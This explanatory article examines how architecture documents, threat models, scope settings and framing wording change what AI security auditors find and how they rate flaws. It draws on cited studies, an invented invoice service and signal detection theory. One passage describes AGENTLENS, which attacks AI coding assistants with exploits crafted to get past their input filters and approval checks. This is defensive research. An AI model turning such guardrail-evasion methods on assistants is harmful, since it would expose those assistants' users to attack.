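# How system context changes what AI security auditors find

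## What is an AI security auditor told besides the code?

An AI security auditor is a language model, working alone or in a pipeline of several agents, that examines software for security flaws and reports them. An agent is a model that can call tools, for instance to open a file or run a test, and continue from the result. Anthropic sells an auditor called Claude Security, OpenAI offers Codex Security, GitHub publishes an open-source auditor, and research groups have built others for particular kinds of software. All of them read code, and most also receive system context, which is text about how the parts of the system connect, what the audit should cover, and whom the owners trust. This context can change which flaws an auditor finds, misses or dismisses, and how serious it considers each one.

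### From source code to a rated finding

GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes one auditor step by step. The model first divides a repository, the store of a project's code, into components. For each component, it records in a database where outside input arrives and what an ordinary user may do there. A separate task reads these notes and suggests kinds of flaw the component might contain, with instructions not to check them yet. Another task, with no memory of the earlier conversation, treats every suggestion as unproven and checks it against the source code. It has to name files and line numbers and describe a realistic attack, and its instructions allow it to conclude that there is no flaw.

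The model suggested 1,003 issues across about 40 repositories, mostly web applications with many users. Of these, 139 passed the checking task, and merging duplicates left 91. GitHub's researchers reviewed those by hand and could not reproduce 20, judged 52 to have very little impact, and kept 19 as worth reporting.

An auditor produces a list of findings. Each finding reports one flaw, with its location, an explanation and a severity rating from Low to Critical. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, each of Claude Security's findings also includes the evidence, an account of how the attack would work, and its preconditions. Many auditors tie the severity rating to a score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard from the non-profit FIRST that rates a flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10. On the version 3 scale used by the US National Vulnerability Database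 (NVD), scores up to 3.9 are Low, up to 6.9 Medium, up to 8.9 High, and anything above that Critical.

### Why the code often cannot settle the matter

A single function rarely contains enough information to judge whether it is vulnerable. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 138 functions with real vulnerabilities and a summary of each confirmed defect, then had it decide whether the function's own text would have been enough to recognise the flaw. The model judged the text insufficient for 99 of them (71.7 percent). The missing evidence was most often in a function that the flawed one calls, and less often in its callers, in the earlier path of the data or in definitions elsewhere. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) had put the share at 100 percent for 151 functions from widely used datasets, but it asked a more demanding question, which was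 whether the function would still be vulnerable if the right surroundings did not exist. In one of its examples, a function fails if a certain argument is empty, and only the callers determine whether that can happen. The different question probably explains a good part of the gap between the two figures.

Both figures concern context that is itself code, which an auditor with search tools can fetch. A harder problem is that a product's security policy may not be in the code at all, so an auditor can read every file and still not know whether a behaviour is a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, define a vulnerability partly as something that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Under these rules, behaviour without any security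 impact should not count, and a physical attack should count only if the product has a feature, claim or policy that defends against it. So the same line of code can be a vulnerability in one product and harmless in another, depending on the policy.

GitHub gives the example of a command-line tool designed to run whatever script its user supplies. A way to slip an extra command into it may be a bug, but an attacker gains nothing from it, because anyone who can use the tool can already run any script. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) builds the same idea into its definitions. It defines the attacker as an untrusted actor on the other side of a boundary, and counts a flaw as exploitable only if it gives that attacker a new capability, such as reading a file or getting past a login.

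Context can also reveal flaws in code that looks harmless. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) audit roots of trust, the chips or parts of chips that make sure a computer starts only with authorised software. One of these, Caliptra, accepted certain commands without checking the caller's privilege level. This caused no crash or memory corruption, but it was a flaw because the project reserves those commands for privileged callers. Another, OpenTitan, stores true and false as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0, and repeats some checks immediately after they succeed. These measures are meant to stop an attacker who physically disturbs the chip to try to flip one bit or skip one instruction. They look redundant to an auditor without the design documents, but the real flaw is a place where the second check is missing.

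People who know the code well can still disagree about which findings to accept. Three Caliptra maintainers labelled findings for MacDonald and colleagues, and on the 56 findings that more than one of them judged, pairs of reviewers agreed only 51 percent of the time. One maintainer, who gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw by itself than to whether a required countermeasure was missing, rejected 32 of the 56, while the main reviewer rejected 15.

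### An invoice service and its documents

An invented online invoice service makes the different kinds of context easier to compare. Its login gateway receives requests from the internet and checks that the sender has logged in. Behind the gateway, a customer interface lets customers search, read and edit their invoices. Administrators have their own tool on the same server. Every night, an import job reads invoice files that suppliers have uploaded.

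An architecture document describes a system's parts, how they connect and which protections sit where. The one for the invoice service includes these lines:

> Every customer request goes through the login gateway.
> The gateway checks that the requested invoice belongs to the customer.
> The administrators' tool accepts connections only from the office network.

Some reviews start from a design document before any code exists. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton describes one that compared the design document with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

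A scope definition states which components and kinds of flaw the audit covers and which it leaves out:

> Covered: login gateway, customer interface, administrators' tool.
> Not covered: import job; attacks that only slow the service down.

The scope is often a setting rather than a document. Claude Security lets a team mark a repository as "context only", so the auditor reads it but doesn't report findings in it. OpenAI's Codex Security command-line tool has one option that limits a scan to chosen folders or files and another for adding architecture documents, security policies and threat models.

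A threat model states what the owners want to protect, from which attackers, and whom or what the system trusts:

> The system must protect each customer's invoices from every other customer. An attacker can be anyone on the internet, including a customer with an account. Administrators are trusted and may run any command on the server.

A threat model lists threats rather than bugs. Anthropic's *threat-model* instruction file includes a test for telling them apart. If patching one line of code makes an entry disappear, the entry was a vulnerability, not a threat.

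A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Architecture documents and threat models both record such points:

> Internet to login gateway: anyone can send anything.
> Supplier to import job: file names and contents come from outside the company.

Real threat models look much like this and can be short. MacDonald and colleagues used threat models of 59 to 84 lines. The sample in OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* is a single paragraph that names the service's inputs and ends with priorities for the review: "Focus review on auth checks, upload parsing, and service-to-service trust boundaries." The threat model of Apache Magpie, an open-source project that helps other projects handle vulnerabilities, treats its language model's provider as a trusted component and puts physical access to the operator's workstation out of scope.

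AI models may have written all of this context. Codex Security drafts a threat model from the code and lets the team edit it, and Claude Security works similarly. The systems that Shakevsky and colleagues examined had no precise threat model, so agents inferred the trust boundaries from official documentation. An auditor may therefore work from another model's reading of the same code, including any mistakes in that reading.

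The invoice service has four flaws.

| Flaw | What is wrong | What the documents state | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The customer interface pastes search text into a database query, so any customer can read and change everyone's invoices (an injection flaw) | Customers are possible attackers | Vulnerability |
| B | The administrators' tool pastes a file name into a system command, so an administrator can add further commands (command injection) | Administrators may run any command | Bug, but not a vulnerability |
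| C | The customer interface returns any invoice whose number a customer enters, with no check of ownership | The gateway checks ownership, which is false: it checks only the login | Vulnerability |
| D | The import job opens any file on the server that a supplier's upload names | The import job is out of scope | Vulnerability |

The verdict on B holds only while administrators alone can supply the file name. If the file name included a customer's company name, B would be as serious as A. For C, the gateway's code is enough to expose the false sentence, provided that the auditor reads the code instead of trusting the document. Leaving D out of scope affects whether the audit reports it, but not how dangerous it is.

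### Two points of entry

Audits use system context before the search to direct the auditor, and after the search to filter and rate the findings. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* recommends using the threat model for both purposes, and MacDonald and colleagues' pipeline shows in detail how this works.

Before the search, a configuration file lists the source files to examine, and one agent writes a summary of the project's architecture, trust boundaries and any deliberate design choices that could look like bugs. A separate auditing agent then examines each listed file, with the summary and the threat model in its instructions. For the invoice service, the corresponding steps would send agents to the gateway, the customer interface and the administrators' tool. No agent would audit the import job, so D would remain in place.

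After the search, a reviewing agent receives each finding along with the same summary and threat model. It is sceptical by default. It closes findings that the source code and the threat model do not support, and it revises the severity of the others. A reviewer of the invoice service should keep A and close B, because administrators are trusted. It might also close C because of the false sentence about the gateway.

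Some filtering already happens during the search. The auditing agents in *Mjolnir* have instructions to report a crash only if it leads to a lasting takeover of the chip or corrupts something that survives a restart, because the chip resets itself after a crash. This filtering makes the auditor's work harder to check, because an agent leaves no record of a candidate it decides not to write down on the basis of the threat model. When the reviewing agent closes a finding, its verdict stays in the finding's record, where a person can look it up and disagree.

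If a user of Codex Security changes the rating of a finding, the system can use the new rating to refine the threat model for later scans, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*. A user's judgement about one finding, right or wrong, can therefore affect where the system looks next.

### Counting hits and errors

To measure any of this, a tester needs cases whose correct answer is already known. Suppose that an auditor examines 200 pieces of code, of which 20 contain a flaw:

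| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound code | 18 | 162 | 180 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of flawed cases that the auditor flags (16 of 20, or 80 percent). The false positive rate is the share of sound cases that it flags (18 of 180, or 10 percent). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are flawed (16 of 34, or 47 percent).

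Precision depends heavily on the mix of flawed and sound cases. With the same detection and false positive rates but 100 cases of each kind, 80 of the auditor's 90 reports would be correct, a precision of 89 percent. Precision figures from two tests are therefore hard to compare unless the tests had a similar mix.

Nobody knows how many flaws a real codebase contains, so nobody can calculate what share of them an auditor detects. MacDonald and colleagues therefore calculated precision from the maintainers' labels and measured detection separately, on 34 known bugs that Caliptra's developers fixed after the models' training data ended. Shakevsky and colleagues also used known vulnerabilities, and their system detected 64 of 66.

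Precision depends on what graders count as correct. Of GitHub's 91 findings, 78 percent were correct if every reproducible flaw counts, and 21 percent if only flaws worth reporting count. A threat model can settle which standard applies. Graders who follow it will tend to favour an auditor that has read it, which is reasonable as long as the threat model is right.

### Four possible effects

System context can improve the auditor's judgement, meaning its skill at telling flawed code from sound code. For example, an auditor told that customers are possible attackers and administrators are trusted can report a flaw that customers could exploit and drop one that only administrators could. With better judgement, it catches more real flaws without raising more false alarms, or raises fewer false alarms without missing more flaws.

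System context can also change the auditor's willingness to flag, which is how little evidence it needs before it reports something. An auditor told that a gateway guards every request might report less of everything. Suppose it now flags 12 of the 20 flawed cases in the table and 6 of the 180 sound ones. Precision rises from 47 to 67 percent, but the auditor misses eight flaws instead of four and is hardly any better or worse at telling flawed code from sound code.

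An auditor given different context may report the same findings but rate their severity differently. Under Anthropic's published criteria, an attacker's need for a customer login is a reason to rate A High rather than Critical. The false sentence about the gateway could lead an auditor to report C but rate it Low.

Finally, context can change where the auditor looks. If the threat model lists customers as attackers, the auditor spends more effort on the customer interface, where A and C are. The scope definition excludes the import job, where D is, so the auditor cannot assess D, however good its judgement is.

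## Does knowing the system make the findings more accurate?

Security teams that work with AI auditors mostly report that knowing the system makes the findings more accurate. According to Anthropic's May 2026 guide, which draws on work with such teams, the most common cause of false positives is a poor understanding of trust boundaries. An auditor can read the code correctly but be wrong about who controls its inputs. For instance, it may assume that an attacker can edit a configuration file that only the owners can reach. It can also make the opposite mistake, treating a service on the public internet as internal and underreporting its flaws.

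One unnamed team in the guide noticed that the model did best on systems with well-documented threat models, design documents, requirements and constraints. Where the threat model was well defined, the findings "were exploitable 90 percent of the time". A second unnamed team scanned a large project and had a false positive rate of 40 percent. Its findings were reproducible and had proofs of concept, which are small programs or inputs that carry out the attack, but the project's developers rejected the findings because the bugs did not fit their threat model. The security chief of another team complained that the model had "good context of the code, but not good context of us".

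Both percentages are shares of the reported findings, so a false positive rate of 40 percent here means that 40 of every 100 reports were false. The earlier worked example defined the rate differently, which is why its false positive rate was only 10 percent even though 53 percent of the reports were false. Neither team's figure measures how many real flaws the auditor missed.

### Judging a finding against the system's purpose

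GitHub's auditor shows how knowledge of a system can remove false alarms. Before it searches for vulnerabilities, it notes what each component is for and where its security boundary is. It has separate guidelines for libraries and applications, because untrusted input means something different for each. It also records what a user can do in normal operation, which establishes the user's baseline privileges.

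A later task compares every suspected flaw with these notes. It may accept a flaw only if an attacker can gain a privilege through an action that the component is not meant to allow. It must also ignore attacks that start with a stolen password or something similar, since those do not come from an error in the code.

This test rules out an extra command in the command-line tool that exists to run its user's scripts, and flaw B in the invoice service, because neither lets the user do anything beyond their baseline. Flaw A remains a finding because a customer's baseline covers only their own invoices, and the injection gives them access to everyone else's.

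GitHub gives two more examples of findings whose validity depends on the software's purpose. Reverse proxies are meant to forward requests, but scanning tools often report them for server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes a server send requests on their behalf. Some services that build and test software are designed to run arbitrary code inside a sandbox, so doing so is a security risk only if the code can escape.

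The same comparison can reveal a flaw as well as rule one out. In Outline, an application for sharing documents within a team, GitHub's auditor found that anyone allowed to edit a document could also give a group administrator rights over it, which made any user in that group an administrator of the document. The code checked for the right to edit when it should have checked for the right to manage users. That line looks harmless to an auditor who doesn't know what each right is for. In another case, the auditor noticed that people who could only read a document could make an editable duplicate of it, but dismissed this because those readers could copy and paste the text anyway.

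The method works less well where the boundary is unclear. GitHub's auditor had the most trouble with desktop applications, because it is often unclear whether other programs on the same computer count as trusted.

GitHub did not publish a comparison run without the notes about purpose and boundaries. The pipeline's other safeguards, such as its separate checking task, could account for part of its results.

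### Wrong findings and unwanted findings

A finding that a team calls false may be either wrong or unwanted. A wrong finding describes an attack that does not work. An unwanted finding describes an attack that works, but the owners do not consider it a vulnerability or think it is too minor to deal with. In the invoice service, a report of flaw B would be unwanted. A report that customers can delete invoices would be wrong if the code blocked the request somewhere the auditor overlooked.

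Unwanted findings can be the larger problem. They made up 52 of the 72 findings that GitHub's researchers rejected by hand. In Anthropic's guide, the other team's reproducible bugs that developers rejected were also unwanted findings.

Wrong findings and unwanted ones need different remedies. Anthropic reports that a second agent told to disprove each finding roughly halved the rate of non-exploitable findings across the teams it worked with. Requiring that agent to build a working proof of concept brought the rate close to zero. One team of penetration testers, who attack systems with the owners' permission, let its auditor send requests to the running application and read the responses, and nearly all of its findings were then correct. But the team with the 40 percent rate already had proofs of concept. More testing of this sort would not have satisfied the developers, because whether a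 working attack matters depends on the owners' policy.

System context can also help prevent wrong findings if it contains facts missing from the code. GitHub traced many of the findings it could not reproduce to such facts, including protections built into web browsers. Others came from ordinary mistakes, such as when the auditor missed one of several layers of login checks. An architecture document that lists the layers might prevent some of these errors, as might a test system that resembles the real one. Anthropic warns that a test system without the login gateway or firewall used in production will yield attacks that production already blocks.

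A test can sometimes include part of the policy. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of 344 known vulnerabilities in browsers and Linux, runs each Linux proof of concept with the privileges the attacker has under the threat model. If an ordinary user should be able to trigger a flaw, a crash that needs administrator rights does not count, because it reproduces a bug without showing the vulnerability in question. Under this rule, GPT-5.5 solved 78 of the 98 cases open to ordinary users, and GPT-5.4 solved 48.

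GitHub also tried adding more policy after the search. Once its researchers had reviewed enough findings to know which ones they considered too minor, they wrote another task to filter those out. It removed about half of the low-severity findings, along with a couple of borderline ones that the researchers had reported. At those rates, the 91 findings would shrink to about 63, and the share worth reporting would rise from 21 to 27 percent. This modest gain might be smaller on unfamiliar projects, since the researchers based the criteria on findings they had already seen.

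### Other explanations for the 90 percent

The 90 percent figure comes from one team's experience, according to the write-up of a talk by Anthropic's Eugene Yan. Yan suggested a target of above 75 percent. The team did not run a controlled comparison, and the systems with good documentation probably differed in other ways from those without it. People who document their trust boundaries may also write clearer code and make fewer exceptions to their own rules, so an auditor might do better on their software even without seeing the documents.

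The grading could also have favoured an auditor that had read the threat model. If reviewers use the same threat model to decide whether a finding counts, the auditor will agree with them more often. The team wants this agreement when the aim is to reduce unwanted findings, but it isn't evidence that the auditor has become better at establishing whether an attack works.

Another possibility is that the documents only made the auditor less willing to flag code. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Shahriar and colleagues attached notes such as earlier scan results to single functions and concluded that the notes mainly changed how willing models were to flag code.

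The practitioners' account is still plausible, because the mechanism is clear and, in the 40 percent case, the developers gave their reason for rejecting the findings. But isolating the effect of context requires an experiment that changes the context and keeps the software the same.

### Removing the context

*Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this sort on 35 real C and C++ repositories. Each contained a known vulnerability that either exposed information or let someone take unauthorized actions. These flaws are hard to find by reading a single function. For example, one function in libvirt, a program for managing virtual machines, sets how long the program waits for a reply. Every line is correct, but the function lacks a check to reject clients with read-only access, so such a client can set the wait to zero and disrupt the service.

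Before their system examines any function, an agent reads the repository and writes a summary of it. The summary covers:

- the software's purpose
- the users and programs that call it
- the objects it has to protect
- the information it gives out
- the interfaces and trust boundaries between its parts

The summary resembles a short architecture document combined with parts of a threat model, but does not state who may access what. The auditor then receives each selected function with the summary and some neighbouring code, such as the functions it calls. The auditor names the function's sensitive operations, works out what must be true for each to be safe, and checks whether the code ensures it.

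The complete system found 20 of the 35 known flaws with Claude Opus 4.7 and 14 with GPT-5.4. When the researchers removed the summary, it found 11 and 8, respectively. When they instead kept the summary and removed the code next to the function, it found 13 and 9, so the summary was at least as useful as that code. The auditor found the libvirt flaw only with the summary. The researchers gave credit for a finding only if it identified both the right operation and the right missing condition.

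To see what context did to false alarms, one can compare the system with a simpler auditor that saw each function alone. The system normally discards a complaint if it has the same complaint about many similar operations in the repository. The counts below come from before that step, so that the discarding does not get mixed up with the effect of context:

| Model | What the auditor saw | Known flaws found, of 35 | Other findings |
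|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Function alone | 9 | 2,009 |
| Opus 4.7 | Function, neighbouring code and summary | 20 | 2,309 |
| GPT-5.4 | Function alone | 8 | 5,516 |
| GPT-5.4 | Function, neighbouring code and summary | 14 | 4,920 |

The auditor with context found about twice as many known flaws. Its other findings rose by 15 percent with one model and fell by 11 percent with the other. If context had only made the auditor more likely to report flaws of any kind, its other findings would probably have risen much more. The auditor with context also followed a more structured procedure, so context may not explain the whole difference. Some of the other findings may be real but unconfirmed flaws, because the researchers counted everything except the known vulnerability as false.

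Even with context, a reviewer would face a lot of work. After the system discarded duplicate findings, Opus 4.7 had produced 1,732 other findings, or about 87 for each known flaw. Context improved detection here, but the reports were still far from 90 percent correct.

The experiment also tested context where it was likely to help, because the researchers chose flaws that an auditor must know the application's rules to recognise. Context may matter less for a memory error that is visible in one function. The researchers also drew their summary from the repository, so it could bring together scattered facts but could not supply a decision that the owners had never written down. The result supports giving an auditor an organised description of the system, but is weaker evidence about the value of knowledge that only the owners have.

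A second experiment removed information about defences. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited five AI coding assistants with a system that maps how outside input could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or writing a file. The map marks both suspected weaknesses and guardrails, such as input filters, permission checks and requests for the user's approval. A language model then writes an attack that takes the guardrails into account, and the system tries it on the running assistant. From 70 possible routes, the researchers confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 8 of them in the assistant Aider.

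Without the guardrail information, the system confirmed fewer than 8 flaws in Aider. Some of its attacks contained characters that Aider filters out, and others targeted files that Aider does not allow access to. The researchers report similar trends on the other four assistants. A small drop could be normal variation, though. When the researchers repeated the attack-writing stage five times with all the information available, the system confirmed 7 or 8 flaws in Aider each time, with an average of 7.2.

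The guardrail information improved the auditor's ability to prove a flaw. The flaws were there in both versions, but without that information some of the attacks never reached them. This helps a team that accepts only findings with a working attack. However, the experiment provides no evidence about false alarms, because neither the full system nor any reduced version produced an unconfirmed finding on Aider. Like the summary in *Antaeus*, the guardrail information came from the software's own code, prompts and settings, so the experiment did not test documents from the owners.

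### Adding documents to a fixed auditor

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether complete architecture documents or threat models make an AI auditor's findings on whole repositories more accurate. In such a test, the same model would audit the same software with and without the documents, and both sets of findings would be graded the same way.

The nearest thing is an experiment by Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*. They audited a production system that passes requests between applications and language models, about 150 files of it, whose vulnerabilities were not public at the time. The study mostly concerns maps of how functions call one another, but one version of the auditor received excerpts from the repository's documentation, configuration and deployment files. Four models ran each version twice.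 Here are the averages with the study's standard instructions alone, and with the excerpts:

| Model | Confirmed flaws | Reports rejected or left unconfirmed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 → 84.0 | 6.5% → 6.6% | $108 → $111 |
| Composer-2.5 | 91.5 → 69.0 | 11.2% → 16.2% | $20 → $7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.5 → 31.5 | 28.4% → 14.8% | $71 → $13 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.0 → 17.5 | 20.8% → 17.8% | $0.22 → $0.25 |

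Composer-2.5 and GLM-5.1 did much worse with the excerpts, but the excerpts may not be the cause. Both models also cost far less to run with them, which suggests that they did less work. The runs without excerpts came from another part of the study, so something other than the documents may have changed. The results for GPT-5.5 and Gemma-4-31B are easier to interpret because their costs were similar with and without the excerpts. GPT-5.5 confirmed 91 and 82 flaws in its two runs without the excerpts and 92 and 76 with them. Gemma-4-31B confirmed 19 and 23 without them and 18 and 17 with them. With so few runs, these differences could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the excerpts helped either model find more flaws.

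This is weak evidence against threat models, because the excerpts were not a threat model. A program selected them by matching words, and nobody had written them to tell an auditor whom to trust. The standard instructions also already included a general policy that a proxy or firewall in front of the application could not adequately replace a login or permission check inside it. An excerpt describing a proxy or firewall would therefore have given the auditor little reason to drop a finding.

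The excerpts were also available only during the search. Each model rechecked its own findings without them, although practitioners recommend using a threat model at that stage too. The final reviewers counted a flaw if they could confirm it from the source and with a working attack. Galea Curmi and Wilde point out that the maintainers might accept some of these flaws as tolerable risks, or already block them with protections outside the code. If a threat model had led the auditor to leave out such a flaw, the reviewers would have counted it as missed, even though the maintainers would not have wanted the report.

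## Does context improve detection, or only the willingness to report?

An auditor that reports more real flaws after reading a document may have become better at recognising them, or it may just be flagging more code, whether or not it is flawed. To tell which, researchers have to test the auditor on both sound and flawed functions and change only the text around the code. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this with eight language models in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*.

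Their main test set paired 435 flawed C and C++ functions with 435 sound counterparts. They also used 1,242 pieces of Java code and 970 of Python. All of these were flawed, so they could show changes in the detection rate but not in false alarms. A model saw one piece of code at a time and had to state whether it was vulnerable, where the flaw was, and why, in ten words at most.

The neutral instruction was to review the code and identify whether it was safe or vulnerable. The other instructions drew on three biases from human psychology. The halo effect is the tendency to let a good impression of one of a person's traits colour judgements about the rest. The framing effect is a change in people's choices when the same facts are worded differently. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to whatever information comes first. In a classic experiment, people who had seen the random number 65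 estimated that African countries made up 45 percent of United Nations members, while those who had seen 10 estimated 25 percent.

The researchers wrote two wordings for each bias, and each wording had a reassuring and an alarming version:

| Context | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation 1 | The author is a principal security engineer, formerly of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero | The author is a newly hired junior developer |
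| Reputation 2 | The author is a long-time contributor known for efficient code | The author is a first-time contributor with a history of inefficient code |
| Framing 1 | Recognising safe code prevents delays | Missing vulnerable code can cause a breach |
| Framing 2 | Check that the code keeps to the guidelines for secure coding | Look for places where the code may violate those guidelines |
| Anchoring 1 | An automated analysis marked the code SAFE | An automated analysis marked the code VULNERABLE |
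| Anchoring 2 | The code passed its security checks | The code did not pass its security checks |

### How far the verdicts moved

All eight models changed some of their verdicts. The average shift was 33.2 percent for framing, 23.5 percent for anchoring and 18.4 percent for reputation. The shift is the gap between the detection rates with the reassuring and alarming texts, divided by the detection rate under the neutral instruction. For example, a model that detects 50 percent of the flaws under the neutral instruction, 45 percent with the reassuring text and 60 percent with the alarming text has a shift of 30 percent. The same gap produces a larger shift in a model with a lower detection rate under the neutral instruction.

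This table compares the models by how many percentage points their detection rates on the C and C++ functions rose from the reassuring version to the alarming one. It lists the first wording before the second. A minus sign means the model detected more flaws with the reassuring text.

| Model | Reputation | Framing | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13, 21 | 36, 15 | 9, 10 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18, 46 | 35, 30 | 41, 20 |
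| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17, 17 | 20, 22 | 25, 17 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 22, 11 | 26, 30 | 28, 10 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 24, 26 | 30, 26 | −9, 22 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4, 1 | 21, 11 | −9, 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1, 0 | 14, 17 | 28, 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4, 0 | 20, 6 | 4, 8 |

Of these 48 gaps, 43 were statistically significant, and the other five all came from the three commercial models at the bottom. Those models were much less sensitive to the author's reputation than the five open ones, but framing still changed their rates a good deal. The reassuring and alarming versions did not always move a model equally far from its neutral rate, which the gaps don't show.

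Framing was the only type of context that moved every model in the expected direction. GPT 5.2 detected more flaws when the code was attributed to the security engineer than to the junior developer, and fewer when an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable. Mistral Small 3 also moved in the unexpected direction when given an explicit earlier verdict, but in the usual direction when told that the code had passed or failed its checks. Shahriar and colleagues have no explanation for the reversals. Because models respond differently, a team can't infer from the average effect across models how a sentence of context will affect its own auditor.

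A gap near zero can also be misleading, because changes in individual verdicts can cancel out. On the C and C++ code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 12 flawed functions as safe only when the security engineer was the author, and 15 others only when the junior developer was, so its detection rate was almost the same for both. On the Java code, its detection rate was about 10 points higher when the engineer was the author.

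Stating outright that code is free of a flaw has a similar effect. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that such statements lowered detection in all six models tested, with the smallest drop in Claude Opus 4.5 (6.9 points).

Most kinds of context changed detection more for flaws that require reasoning about what the code does than for flaws with a recognisable pattern. Shahriar and colleagues sorted the 14 most common classes in the C and C++ set into these two groups. The first includes division by zero and use of memory the program has already released, and the second includes writes past the end of a buffer. The author's reputation changed the detection rate by an average of 17.0 points in the first group and 8.6 in the second. The figures were 16.8 and 10.5 for anchoring, and 23.2 and 18.0 for the choice between verifying guidelines and identifying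 violations. Only the wording about consequences affected both groups about equally (25.7 and 24.8).

The likely reason is that the model reaches the same verdict on a recognisable pattern whatever the surrounding text, but is close to undecided on a flaw that takes reasoning. In the invoice service, flaw A is a textbook injection. Flaw C is a missing ownership check in code that looks complete, so the model's verdict on it probably depends more on the wording.

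### Detection and false alarms moved together

When alarming text led a model to detect more flaws, the model usually flagged much more of the sound code too. More careful examination should have increased detection without adding many false positives. Across the 48 combinations of model and wording, each additional percentage point in the detection rate came with an additional 0.99 points in the false positive rate. Llama 3.3 flagged 39 percent of the flawed functions and 35 percent of the sound ones when the author was the long-time contributor, compared with 85 and 80 percent when the author was the first-time contributor. Half the functions in the test set were flawed, and precision stayed close to 50 percent in nearly every condition.

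Even the additional detections often came with a wrong explanation. GPT 5.2 judged nine flawed functions safe under the neutral instruction and with the junior developer as author, but flagged them with the security engineer as author. Its explanation identified the actual flaw in two of the nine, was partly right in two, and was wrong in five. One of the functions would crash the program if an input file contained duplicate names. GPT 5.2 instead reported a nonexistent dangling pointer, which is a reference to memory that is no longer valid. Nine cases from one model are too few for a reliable error rate, though the researchers saw the same behaviour in all eight models.

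The detection rate in this experiment counts all nine as successes, because it depends only on the verdict. A developer who received the five wrong explanations would look for flaws that do not exist and might close the reports. Those five findings would have failed the stricter grading in the *Antaeus* experiment.

### Separating skill from willingness

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, measures an auditor's skill at detecting flaws separately from its willingness to report them. It models the auditor as scoring every function by how suspicious it looks and reporting those above a threshold. The scores of sound functions form one bell curve, and the scores of flawed functions form another, higher on the scale. Skill is the distance between the two curves, and willingness to report depends on the threshold.

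Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, which in the terms used here are:

> d' = z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate)
>
> c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false positive rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first number, d' ("d prime"), is the distance between the two curves, and it is 0 for an auditor that flags flawed and sound code equally often. The second, c, is the criterion, the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the auditor tends not to flag code, and a negative c means it tends to flag it.

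Suppose an auditor detects 80 percent of flawed functions and wrongly flags 30 percent of sound ones. After it reads a new document, the rates rise to 90 and 45 percent. The last row shows a real improvement for comparison. The precision column assumes that one function in ten is flawed.

| | Detection rate | False positive rate | d' | c | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the document | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 23% |
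| After the document | 90% | 45% | 1.41 | −0.58 | 18% |
| A more skilful auditor | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 25% |

The document hardly changed d', which stays near 1.4, but it shifted c well towards flagging. Among 1,000 functions, the auditor with the document finds 90 of the 100 flaws instead of 80, and wrongly flags 405 sound functions instead of 270. A team that looked only at the detection rate would conclude that the document had helped the auditor recognise flaws.

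Precision can also rise without any improvement in detection. The auditor in the earlier example became more precise after learning about a gateway, but its d' went from 2.12 to 2.09 while c rose from 0.22 to 0.79, which means it had only become more reluctant to report.

The same formulas work on the rates that Shahriar and colleagues published:

| Model and context | Detection rate | False positive rate | d' | c |
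|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, code marked SAFE | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, neutral | 73% | 63% | 0.27 | −0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, code marked VULNERABLE | 89% | 84% | 0.26 | −1.11 |
| Llama 3.3, long-time contributor | 39% | 35% | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3, neutral | 52% | 49% | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.3, first-time contributor | 85% | 80% | 0.21 | −0.94 |

In both models, c changes a lot and d' very little. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the pattern less well. Its d' was the highest of the eight models under the neutral instruction, at about 0.5, but fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 under the four framing instructions. The drop may be due to chance, which is hard to rule out because the researchers left Gemini out of their repeated runs. It could also mean that wording can reduce a model's skill when the model has some skill to begin with.

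Models on other tasks also show a separation between skill and willingness to act. Dong and colleagues compared two models that were about equally accurate at deciding when to use a tool, although one rarely used it and the other used it in most cases. They could also shift a model's criterion by adjusting its internal activity, without a significant change in skill. In their own test, two releases of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters had criteria on opposite sides of neutral, so replacing an auditor's model with a newer version might change how much it flags in the same documents.

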